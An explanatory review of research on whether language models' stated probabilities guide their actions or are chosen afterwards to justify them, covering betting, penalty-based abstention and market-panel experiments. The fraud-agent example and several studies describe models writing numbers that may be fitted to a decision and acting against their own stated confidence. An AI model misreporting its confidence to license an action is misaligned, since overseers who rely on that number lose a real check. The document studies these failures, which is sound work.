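# Whether language models' stated probabilities drive their decisions or justify them afterwards

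## What a stated probability is and how it could relate to an action

An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools that let it use text to take actions such as sending a message, moving money or filing a report. Suppose a company gives an agent its invoices and tells it to report suspected fraud only if it is at least 90% sure. The agent works through the files, sends the compliance office a report about one supplier, and writes that the probability of fraud is 95%. It appears to have followed the rule by estimating the probability, comparing the estimate with 90%, and then acting.

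The record doesn't establish that sequence, though. Something else in the files may have led the agent to report, and it may then have written 95% because the rule requires a number above 90 for a report. In that case the rule doesn't protect anyone from unfounded reports, especially where the company's only check on the agent's certainty is the number the agent wrote.

### How a model produces the number

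A stated probability is the number a language model writes when someone asks it how likely something is. When the question is whether the model's own answer is correct, the usual term is verbal confidence, which can be a number or a label such as "almost certain". The model generates a phrase like "95%" the same way it generates any other text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

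Token confidence is based on the probability a model assigns to its answer just before giving it. For a multiple-choice question with options 1 to 4, the model assigns a probability to each digit, and the probability of the digit it picks is its raw token confidence. Raw values usually need rescaling to match how often the model is right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, divided the model's score for each digit by a constant before converting the scores into probabilities, and tuned the constant on 1,000 separate questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which means that the raw probabilities were much too extreme. Below, token confidence means the rescaled version.

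Verbal and token confidence can differ greatly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on a group of models that got only 16% to 29% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark. Their average verbal confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. These were weak performers on a hard test, and their overconfidence varied with the task. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that published comparisons disagree about which signal is better in general, and that the ranking can flip with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

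A model's stated confidence seems to reflect an assessment that it computes along with its answer and retrieves when asked. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They found that the model's internal activity at the line break immediately after its answer already carried information about the confidence it would go on to write. When they copied the activity at that position from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the written confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in written confidence, while the activity after the answer explained 38%. These results don't show whether the same assessment influences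 what the model does.

Calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes, so it also does not show whether those probabilities drive decisions. Stated probabilities are well calibrated if events happen as often as they imply. For example, about 80% of the suppliers to which the agent gives an 80% probability of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting cases into bins by confidence. An agent could state perfectly calibrated probabilities but ignore them when it acts, reporting every supplier whose invoices exceed $50,000 and no others. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a decision maker can act in good faith on a badly calibrated belief, and that a model can write probabilities that do not reflect whatever governs its decisions.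 Real models may leave useful probabilities unused. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that a simple outside rule applied to models' verbal confidence would have earned better scores than the models' own decisions did.

### The threshold that the costs imply

A rule such as "at least 90% sure" looks arbitrary, but it corresponds to a judgement about costs. Let p be the probability that the supplier committed fraud, C_false the cost of reporting an innocent supplier, and C_missed the cost of letting a fraud pass. Correct decisions cost nothing. Reporting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it goes wrong only if the supplier is innocent. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Reporting is at least as good as silence when

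(1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_missed.

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false ≤ p × (C_false + C_missed), and hence

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a false report is 19 times as costly as a missed fraud, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. By setting its threshold at 0.90, the company in the example has in effect decided that one false accusation is as bad as nine undetected frauds. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs and each cost in the formula becomes the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. Elkan also noted that the best action can be one that would be wrong in the more probable case. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, under the 90% rule,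 the agent should not report a supplier that is 85% likely to be a fraud.

Many experiments use answering in place of reporting. The model either commits to an answer or abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns on average

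q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points and for t = 0.95 it is 19, the same ratios as in the fraud case, since the point forgone by abstaining plays the part of the missed report. An experimenter can thus convey one and the same threshold as a percentage, as a pair of costs or as the odds on a bet. The term instructed threshold covers all of these.

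### Driving, fitting and a shared cause

The agent's 95% could relate to its report in three main ways. First, the number may drive the action, in which case the model arrives at 95%, compares it with 90%, and reports because 95% is higher. Second, the model may fit the number to the action. Something else inclines it to report, and it states a probability high enough to permit the report, much as people with choice-supportive bias come to think better of an option because they picked it. Third, an internal state, such as an overall assessment of how bad the files look, may lead to both the high number and the report, without either leading to the other. A given model could well show some of each.

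Changing the threshold in an agent's instructions shows whether its stated probability drives its action or is fitted to it. For example, an agent told to report above 90% might write 95% and report. If the threshold is then raised to 97% and the files stay the same, an agent whose number drives its action should still write 95%, because the evidence has not changed, and should now stay silent. An agent that fits its number to the action should still report, and should now write about 98%. The test also works when the threshold is lowered. An agent that is disinclined to report, and writes 85% to stay under a 90% threshold, should write something like 75% when the threshold falls to 80%.

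Only cases between the old and new thresholds are informative. An agent that gives a supplier 99% will report that supplier under either rule and has no reason to change the number, whichever hypothesis is true. Real results can also match neither hypothesis's prediction. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which moves the threshold from about 9% to about 99%, and found that neither verbal confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much. The models were not fitting their stated confidence to the rule, and that confidence was not driving their decisions to abstain. The clear sign of fitting is a number that changes while the action stays the same. If both change, the result is harder to interpret, since a model may drift towards 97% merely because "97%" now appears in its instructions.

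This test may not distinguish driving from a shared cause, because both hypotheses can predict the same result. If the internal state depends on the evidence, and the model in effect applies the threshold to that state, raising the threshold will change the action but not the number. An experimenter can separate the hypotheses by replacing the written 95% with 60% before the agent acts. The agent should then not make the report if the written number drives its action, but should still make it if the number and the action share a cause. The experimenter can also alter the internal state directly. If there is a shared cause, the number and the action should then change together, and the action should change even when the model writes no number.

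There is good evidence that a model can follow a threshold without stating a probability. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer or abstain according to a target accuracy in its prompt, without reporting a probability. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is below the highest target of 90%, but the model's behaviour clearly tracks the target. An earlier training method had left behaviour almost the same at every target. He and colleagues attribute that failure largely to a step that rescaled the rewards within each batch of sampled answers, which mostly cancelled the differences in penalty that the model was supposed to learn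 from.

Some researchers have adopted the shared-cause view. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models rate their confidence in an answer and later choose whether to stand behind it. He claims that the rating and the choice reflect one internal state, but says he is not claiming that the rating causes the choice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, model probabilities and decisions as noisy products of a single hidden degree of belief. They caution that a model may decide without first producing the probability it would have stated and then applying the rule, although more capable models come closer to behaving as if they did.

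Correlation alone cannot decide between these hypotheses. Suppose the agent reviews 200 suppliers, gives 40 of them a probability of 90% or more, and reports exactly those 40. This perfect match would occur if the agent compared each number with the threshold, if it picked 40 suppliers and then chose suitable numbers for them, or if one internal assessment produced both the numbers and the reports. Reviewing 2,000 suppliers would not help to distinguish these cases. Comparing the sizes of two correlations has a similar weakness. Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This could mean that verbal confidence contains something besides evidence of correctness, but a noisy estimate of correctness alone would give the same result if the model stood by its answer whenever the estimate exceeded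 some cut-off. The estimate would then determine the choice exactly but predict correctness only roughly. Kumaran needed further analyses to tell these two explanations apart.

### Measuring how well a number predicts an action

Most of these studies express predictive power as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the agent reported has a higher number than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half.

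Suppose the agent reported three suppliers, to which it had given probabilities of 95%, 90% and 70%, and did not report two others, at 80% and 60%. Matching each reported supplier with each unreported one gives six pairs. The reported supplier has the higher probability in every pair except 70% against 80%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the same five suppliers are instead grouped by whether they in fact committed fraud, the AUROC measures how well the probabilities track the truth, and its value may be quite different.

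AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so subtracting 50 points from each would leave it unchanged. It therefore cannot detect miscalibration or show whether an agent followed its rule. For example, an agent that reports all and only the suppliers to which it assigns a probability of at least 60% has a perfect AUROC, but it breaks the 90% rule every time it reports a supplier at 75%. To detect such violations, researchers estimate the implied threshold, which is the level of belief at which the model acts half the time, and compare it with the instructed threshold.

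### Asking in one conversation or in two

A model's context is all the text it can take into account as it writes the next token. If an experimenter asks for the number and the action in the same context, whichever comes second can depend on the first. An agent that writes "95%" before deciding whether to report can use that number in its decision, while one that reports first can fit the number to the report. Putting the number first does not rule out fitting, because the model's internal computation may already favour reporting before it writes the number.

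The alternative is to ask for the probability and the decision in separate, fresh conversations that include the same files. The stated probability and the action then cannot influence each other, so any agreement between them must come from what the conversations share, which is the files and the model itself. Yamin and colleagues chose this design because studies of people had shown that asking for someone's beliefs can change what they do next.

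Contamination also occurs in models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Token confidence from an earlier run, whose prompt contained no threshold and no option to abstain, helped predict abstention across the whole range, and the threshold had an independent influence. When token confidence came from the prompt that contained the threshold, it predicted abstention almost by itself and the threshold added very little. This suggests that the instruction had already influenced the confidence, so that a measurement of this kind partly reflects the decision it is supposed to explain.

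When a model gives its probability and its action in separate conversations, its reasoning may also differ between them. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several chains of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities for a single case was due to which chain preceded them. A probability from one conversation can therefore conflict with an action from another simply because the reasoning differed. To avoid this, Smolin and Wilder copied one chain of reasoning into several conversations and ended each with a different question, so that the answers shared the same reasoning but could not influence one another.

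In the fraud agent example, a study can't detect fitting if none of its conversations mention the 90% rule or the report, because the model then has nothing to fit its number to. To look for fitting, an experimenter has to ask for the number in a conversation that also contains the files, the rule and the report, ask for it again in a conversation without the rule or the report, and compare the two numbers.

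## Bets placed against the model's own odds

A bet makes it easy to compare a stated probability with an action, because the price sets the threshold for buying. A contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying for anyone who thinks the event is more than 50% likely. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models to estimate the probability of future events and to bet on them. At best, a model bet on the side its own odds favoured 79% of the time.

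Pal and colleagues posted the first version in November 2025. The current version, retitled *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, keeps the betting experiment and a second experiment in which a user disputes the model's answer. The first version also tested whether models correctly revise a patient's probability of diabetes after seeing new measurements. The current version replaces that with a test of whether models use a search tool more often on trivia questions they are less sure about.

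### How the betting worked

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. All are now at least a year old. The 366 questions came from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and all opened after the models' training data ended. One asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

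Pal and colleagues measured each model's odds in two ways, using prompts that didn't mention a market. For the verbal measure, the model analysed the question and then gave a probability between 0 and 1. For the token measure, it answered only T (the event will happen) or F (it won't), and its odds were the probability it assigned to T divided by the combined probability of T and F.

The betting prompt contained the same question and a market price taken from the Metaculus forecast. The model received $100 and had to form its own estimate, compare it with the price, and place a bet. The paper's first version describes a prompt that presented the market as fair and free of arbitrage, which might have led a model to adopt the price as its estimate. The prompt printed in the current version instead includes a warning that the market is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds.

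Suppose a model states a probability of 60% and the price of "yes" is 50 cents. A "yes" contract gains 50 cents if the event happens and loses 50 cents if it doesn't, so its average gain is

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 cents.

A "no" contract also costs 50 cents, and it pays out only if the event doesn't happen. Its average gain is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = −10 cents. In general, if p is the stated probability and m is the price of "yes" as a fraction of a dollar, buying "yes" gains p − m on average and buying "no" gains m − p. The price is therefore the instructed threshold, and the favoured side depends only on whether p is above or below it. The favoured side can be the less likely outcome according to the stated probability. If the model states 60% and "yes" costs 75 cents, it should buy "no", which gains 15 cents on average.

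The right amount to bet depends on the goal. In one condition, the model had to maximise its average winnings (linear utility), so it should stake the full $100 on the favoured side. In the other, it had to maximise the average logarithm of its wealth (logarithmic utility), which penalises large losses more heavily. Under this second goal, the best stake on "yes" is a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of the money, known as the Kelly criterion. With p at 60% and m at 50 cents, that is $20.

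With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet, given their own odds, than if they had bet nothing or had treated every event as a coin toss. The models may simply have had trouble calculating how much to bet, so Pal and colleagues also checked only which side each model chose. No model's choice matched its odds more than 79% of the time, under either measure of those odds and either goal. Several of the stronger models, including the GPT models, bet against their own odds more often than not.

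### Why a bet might land on the wrong side

Risk aversion cannot explain these results. If "yes" has a 60% chance and either side costs 50 cents, a cautious bettor might refuse to bet, because "yes" still loses four times in ten, but "no" loses the same amount six times in ten. The argument also holds at other prices, because the model chose its own stake. A very small bet on the favoured side carries almost no risk and gains money on average, while any bet on the other side loses money on average. A cautious model that had to bet should therefore have put a dollar on the favoured side. Pal and colleagues address this explanation by checking which side the model chose under two goals that differ in their tolerance of risk.

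They also controlled for a basic inability to bet. In one control, the market price implied a 25% chance of heads on a fair coin, so the best bet under the logarithmic goal was about $33 on heads. Most models could get bets of this kind right. One of the two examples in the control prompt mistakenly lists a bet of $13.30 on "no" where the Kelly criterion gives $40, but this doesn't affect which side is right. A more serious limitation is that a fair coin has no likelier side, so the control would not detect a model that bets on whichever outcome it expects, even when that outcome is overpriced, as in the example with 60% and 75 cents.

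Random variation is harder to dismiss. The betting prompt asks for a new estimate, and a model may say 55% on one occasion and 47% on another. Suppose that for a given question a fresh estimate has probability q of being above the price, and that the stated probability and the bet rest on two independent estimates. They agree if both are above the price or both are below it, which has probability

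q² + (1 − q)².

If q is 0.88, the expression is about 0.79, the best match rate that Pal and colleagues observed. So a model could always bet according to its estimate at that moment and still appear inconsistent about a fifth of the time. But the expression is never less than one half, so independent noise can't explain why some models bet against their own odds more than half the time.

Pal and colleagues checked whether the bets were stable and found that a model chose the same side under the linear and logarithmic goals about 85–90% of the time. If the stated probabilities were equally stable and came from the same source as the bets, they should have agreed with the bets about as often. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models act consistently but that their actions don't follow their beliefs.

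The wording of the prompts could produce the same pattern. The printed betting prompt illustrates the Kelly criterion with a single example, where the true probability is ten points above the market price and the right bet is "yes". A model that follows the example will tend to bet "yes" even when it would otherwise have bet "no". If its separately stated odds were below the price on 60% of questions and it always bet "yes", its bets would match its own odds only 40% of the time, and its bets under the two goals would agree perfectly. The coin-toss prompt had an example for each side, so its results can't rule this out. Reversing the example on half of the questions would show how much it affects the bets.

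The measured odds may also be wrong. The token measure is especially doubtful, because a model that thinks an event is 60% likely may be almost certain to answer T when it has to choose between T and F, which would put its measured odds near 100%. If "yes" costs 75 cents, a bet on "no" would then look like a mistake, although it is correct at 60%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to rescale GPT-4o's raw token probabilities heavily for a similar reason. Verbal probabilities avoid this problem but have others. FutureSearch, which tests AI forecasters, had expert human forecasters audit some of the worst predictions by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. In some cases the agent had researched the question well and reached the right conclusion, then stated a probability that contradicted its analysis because the conclusion seemed too extreme. In such cases, acting on the analysis would be better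 than acting on the stated probability. These were selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Pal and colleagues found mismatches with both measures, so a flaw in only one of them is unlikely to be the cause. They still acknowledge that poor methods of extracting confidence may have created some of the inconsistencies.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a probability obtained without the market price poorly predicts a model's bets. It gives weaker evidence about whether a probability the model writes while deciding drives its action, since the model may reach a different estimate in the betting conversation and bet correctly on that one. The experiment also cannot detect fitting, because the models gave their odds without knowing about the bet.

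### When a user disputes the answer

In the other experiment, Pal and colleagues asked a model a question, challenged its answer with a statement such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether it kept the answer. A model whose confidence guides its behaviour should keep answers it is 95% sure of more often than answers it is 55% sure of. The questions came from four benchmarks: Code Execution (the output of short programs), SimpleQA (factual recall), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics).

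Pal and colleagues measured confidence separately from the challenge, and none of their main results uses a number that the model wrote. They asked each of the seven models whether the answer it had given was true, and measured its confidence from the token probabilities of T and F. Showing a model its own answer may inflate its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models give their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. For the three open models, Pal and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the original.

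They then sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and calculated the share that the model kept in each group. The score is the rank correlation between confidence and that share. It is +1 if the share rises at every step up in confidence and −1 if it falls at every step. The score ignores the size of the differences, so a model whose share rose steadily from 60% to 62% would also get +1.

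Averaged over the four benchmarks, the token-based scores were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models ranged from 0.04 for Llama to 0.76 for Gemma. Some individual results were very poor, such as Llama's score of −0.89 on SimpleQA, which means it gave up its confident answers more readily than its doubtful ones.

But that result depends on how confidence is measured. When confidence was measured by repeated sampling, Llama's score on SimpleQA was +0.64, and Mistral's score on GPQA likewise changed from −0.47 to +0.76. Both calculations use the same responses to the challenge, so a negative score may mean that the token measure failed to capture the model's confidence, rather than that the model ignored it.

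Pal and colleagues also asked the open models to write their confidence as a percentage at the end of each answer, so the number was already in the conversation when the challenge came. Scores based on sampling rose by 0.19 for Llama, 0.25 for Gemma and 0.13 for Mistral. Pal and colleagues suggest that having a model state its belief before it acts may reduce the gap between belief and action. But Gemma's score rose almost as much, by 0.24, when they instead told it to answer succinctly, and scores based on token probabilities fell for Llama and Gemma when the models wrote a percentage. The evidence that the written number guided the later choice is therefore weak. It is strongest for Mistral, whose scores rose on both measures.

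### Capability and calibration

These inconsistencies do not necessarily disappear in more capable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the challenge experiment than the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Gemini's score on GPQA was −0.17, so its confidence gave no useful indication of which answers it would keep. The negative sign means little, because with only ten groups a rank correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below −0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

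Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score may even reflect an ability to recognize its own errors. An earlier version of the paper reports that Gemini kept correct answers 34 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, the largest difference among the seven models, compared with only 8 points for GPT-4o mini. When a challenge prompts a capable model to work through the problem again, it may find an error in an answer it had been confident about. Giving up that answer is sensible, but it lowers the score because the score compares the decision with the model's confidence before the challenge.

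Pal and colleagues ranked the models by how close their bets were to the best bets given their own odds, then compared this ranking with the accuracy and calibration of the models' forecasts on 127 other, already resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation with accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.64 in three of the four combinations of measure and goal, and 0.11 in the fourth. The correlation with calibration was slightly positive for verbal probabilities (0.11 and 0.25) and negative for token probabilities (−0.25 and −0.46).

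The negative figures concern the distance from the best bet, which also depends on the size of the stake, so they don't quite support Pal and colleagues' conclusion that well-calibrated models bet against their beliefs more often. Seven models are also too few to establish a correlation of this size, since a rank correlation among seven must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The data therefore can't show that calibration makes the gap worse or that capability has little to do with it. They do show that a model can forecast well and still place bets that don't match its forecasts, so a company that has checked only the calibration of its fraud agent's probabilities still has to test which suppliers the agent reports.

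## Answering under heavy penalties and calling unpredictable markets

Wang and colleagues used RiskEval to test whether models act on their stated confidence when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty. In this procedure, a model either answers a question or abstains, and the penalty for a wrong answer varies. On hard questions, the models kept answering even when the penalty was high enough that abstaining was the better choice, given their stated confidence.

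### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Each prompt included a scoring rule under which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. The model also had to give a numerical confidence. The penalty λ ranged from 0 to 100, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. All ten models date from 2025, and most were small or cheap versions, such as GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions written by experts). For GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, each penalty setting used a sample of only 128 questions.

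Suppose a model writes a confidence of 67%, which was GPT-5-mini's average on Humanity's Last Exam, and a wrong answer costs 10 points. Answering then earns on average

0.67 × 1 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.63 points,

while abstaining earns 0. The threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the model should abstain.

Wang and colleagues define policy consistency as the share of decisions that match what the model's stated confidence implies. Answering in this example counts as a mismatch. The regret is the expected loss from a mismatch, which is 2.63 points here and 0 for a consistent decision. Dividing the regret by 1 + λ gives the normalized regret, 2.63/11 ≈ 0.24, which is also the distance between the stated 0.67 and the threshold of 0.91.

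Both measures treat the stated confidence as accurate, regardless of whether the answer was right. Normalized utility measures actual results as the average score divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always abstains gets 0. The table gives averages on Humanity's Last Exam over penalties of 10 and above. The last column shows the utility when outside code decides whether to answer by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold.

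| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Utility, model's own decisions | Utility, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
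| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-mini's decisions contradicted its stated confidence about three-quarters of the time. At high penalties, each wrong answer contributes nearly −1 to the normalized total, so a utility of −0.537 means the model gave wrong answers to more than half of all the questions.

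A model can be highly consistent and still score badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models, yet it scored much worse than GPT-5-mini. It stated higher confidence, so its stated confidence cleared the threshold for answering more often. A model that always answered and always stated 100% confidence would have perfect consistency and no regret, however often it was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick came close to this on GSM8K, where its average confidence was 99.9% and its consistency at high penalties was 0.994. It was usually right on those easy problems, but its consistency score would have been the same if it hadn't been.

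The abstention rate and the average stated confidence both changed little as the penalty rose, so the stated confidence neither drove the decision to answer nor was adjusted to fit it. An honest estimate should stay stable, since a penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is correct, but the decision to answer should have taken the penalty into account and didn't.

The lack of fitting is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues never told the models the threshold. A model had no figure to fit its confidence to unless it worked out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. A rule such as "at least 90% sure" gives the model that figure directly.

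A model that abstains at the same rate whatever the penalty could still be skipping the questions it is least sure about. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models they tested, even after they accounted for token confidence.

### How much depends on the wording

Wang and colleagues also tried a more explicit prompt, which told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain "to avoid the penalty" if they were not confident enough. Abstention, consistency and regret hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. But the added instruction didn't say how much confidence was enough, so the models still had to derive the threshold from the penalty.

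*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports the same result in a separate test with some larger models. The researchers gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The researchers attribute this to training that gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score.

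However, a different prompt made GPT-5 mini abstain often. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave it obscure factual questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. The model answered 56% of the questions, compared with 97% without these additions, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. Zong and colleagues then made it guess at the questions it had skipped, and found that it had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

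Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which choice maximises a model's expected score. Subtracting 0.4, the reward for abstaining, from each of Zong and colleagues' scores gives 0.6 for a correct answer, −1.4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The penalty is then about 2.3 times the reward, and the threshold for answering is 0.7. RiskEval tested far higher penalties and found little abstention. The comparison is loose because the questions and the rest of the prompt differed, but it suggests that an explicit reward for abstaining influences a model more than a mathematically equivalent penalty for wrong answers.

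Models may also respond better when the decision is easier to isolate. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and made refusal one of the lettered options. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not as much as they should have, and they chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

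A model can abstain more often without following a threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, telling them the minimum probability of being correct at which they should answer. Adding one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised the average abstention rate at a 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon then supplied the probability too, so the models only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but the threshold still had little effect on how often they withheld their own answers.

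### Applying the rule outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the rule to its own stated confidence, a few lines of code can do so by submitting the answer only when that confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's normalized utility at high penalties from −0.537 to −0.087, and it improved the scores of all ten models.

Even so, all ten scores remained below 0 because the models were overconfident, so discarding every answer would have scored higher. Qwen3-Next Thinking's average confidence was 93.5% on questions it mostly got wrong, and many wrong answers passed the test. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, largely because its average confidence was only 51%, so the code withheld almost all of its answers.

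The code can also lower utility when stated confidence is too low. GPT-5-nano was right on nearly all GSM8K problems but stated an average confidence of only 81%, so the code discarded many correct answers. Averaged over all penalties, the model's utility fell slightly, from 0.434 when it ignored its stated confidence to 0.425 when the code applied it. This was the only decline among the ten models and three benchmarks.

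One remedy is to recalibrate the confidence against questions with known answers before applying the threshold. Moon asked a model, in a fresh conversation, for the probability that its answer was correct, and then recalibrated that probability. As the threshold rose from 50% to 75% and 90%, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and 4%, as it should. But the recalibration did not always work on other questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and tested on the more obscure questions of PopQA, the rule let through 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. A company that enforces a 90% rule in code will get decisions that follow the stated confidence, but it still has to check that the confidence is accurate on cases like its own.

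### A market panel that changes the decision

In RiskEval, decisions stayed the same when the penalty for a mistake changed. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, instead varied the information shown to the model, and its decisions changed a great deal while its stated probabilities appeared to change very little.

Aggarwal gave 12 models 40 questions about whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model acted as an analyst's assistant and could give a probability, search the web for information available up to that day, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counts giving any probability, even 50%, as a commitment. When given only the question, the models committed 6.5% of the time. Adding the current price and an earlier one raised this to 14.8%, and a full panel of technical indicators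 raised it to 54.0%. Meanwhile, the stated probability's average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

In a control where the full panel described a different asset, commitment fell to 3.5%, so a large number of figures was not enough by itself to make the models commit. The models could read the panels and were willing to use them. On separate control questions that the panels did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, they responded almost every time and made one error in 859 answers.

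Aggarwal also ran a version with invented data on 24 other cases. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel, which had prices and two indicators, and 37.6% of the time with a full one. Replacing the six main indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date gave 38.3%, and replacing every figure on the panel gave 36.8%. Aggarwal concludes that the authority of the presentation, not the information, leads the models to commit. The results do show that the models weren't picking up a real signal in the figures. But the replacement figures were plausible and the models couldn't detect them, so anyone who trusted such indicators at all would have responded the same way.

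Adding a paragraph that told the models to classify the question as knowable or not before acting reduced commitment under the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent only reduced it to 47.6%. When asked to classify the question under the full panel, the models called it inherently unpredictable 90% of the time, and then committed in fewer than 1% of those cases. A written judgement and the action that follows can therefore agree closely, although the added paragraph may also have worked by drawing attention to the option of declining.

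### Whether the stated probability really stayed still

The evidence that belief barely moved is weaker than the evidence that behaviour changed. The prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to answer, so the figure of 4.7 points comes from about 31 commitments on the bare question and the 7.7 from 257 under the full panel. These are different cases and probably a different mix of models. Models gave no probability when they declined the bare question, so the data can't show whether the panel changed their estimates. Asking every model for a probability in a separate context, with and without the panel, would settle this.

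In a smaller test in the same paper, with seven models and 16 cryptocurrency cases, Aggarwal also asked the models to estimate their predictive edge, and this number did change. As the number of indicators rose from none to seven, commitment rose from 0% to 50% and the average reported edge rose from 2.0 to 14.1. The models may have committed because they estimated a larger edge, or reported a larger edge to match their commitment, or the indicators may have caused both. In each case, the probability of a price rise was the wrong measure, because a model can put it at 55% both when it rates the outcome as unpredictable and when it estimates a small but real advantage.

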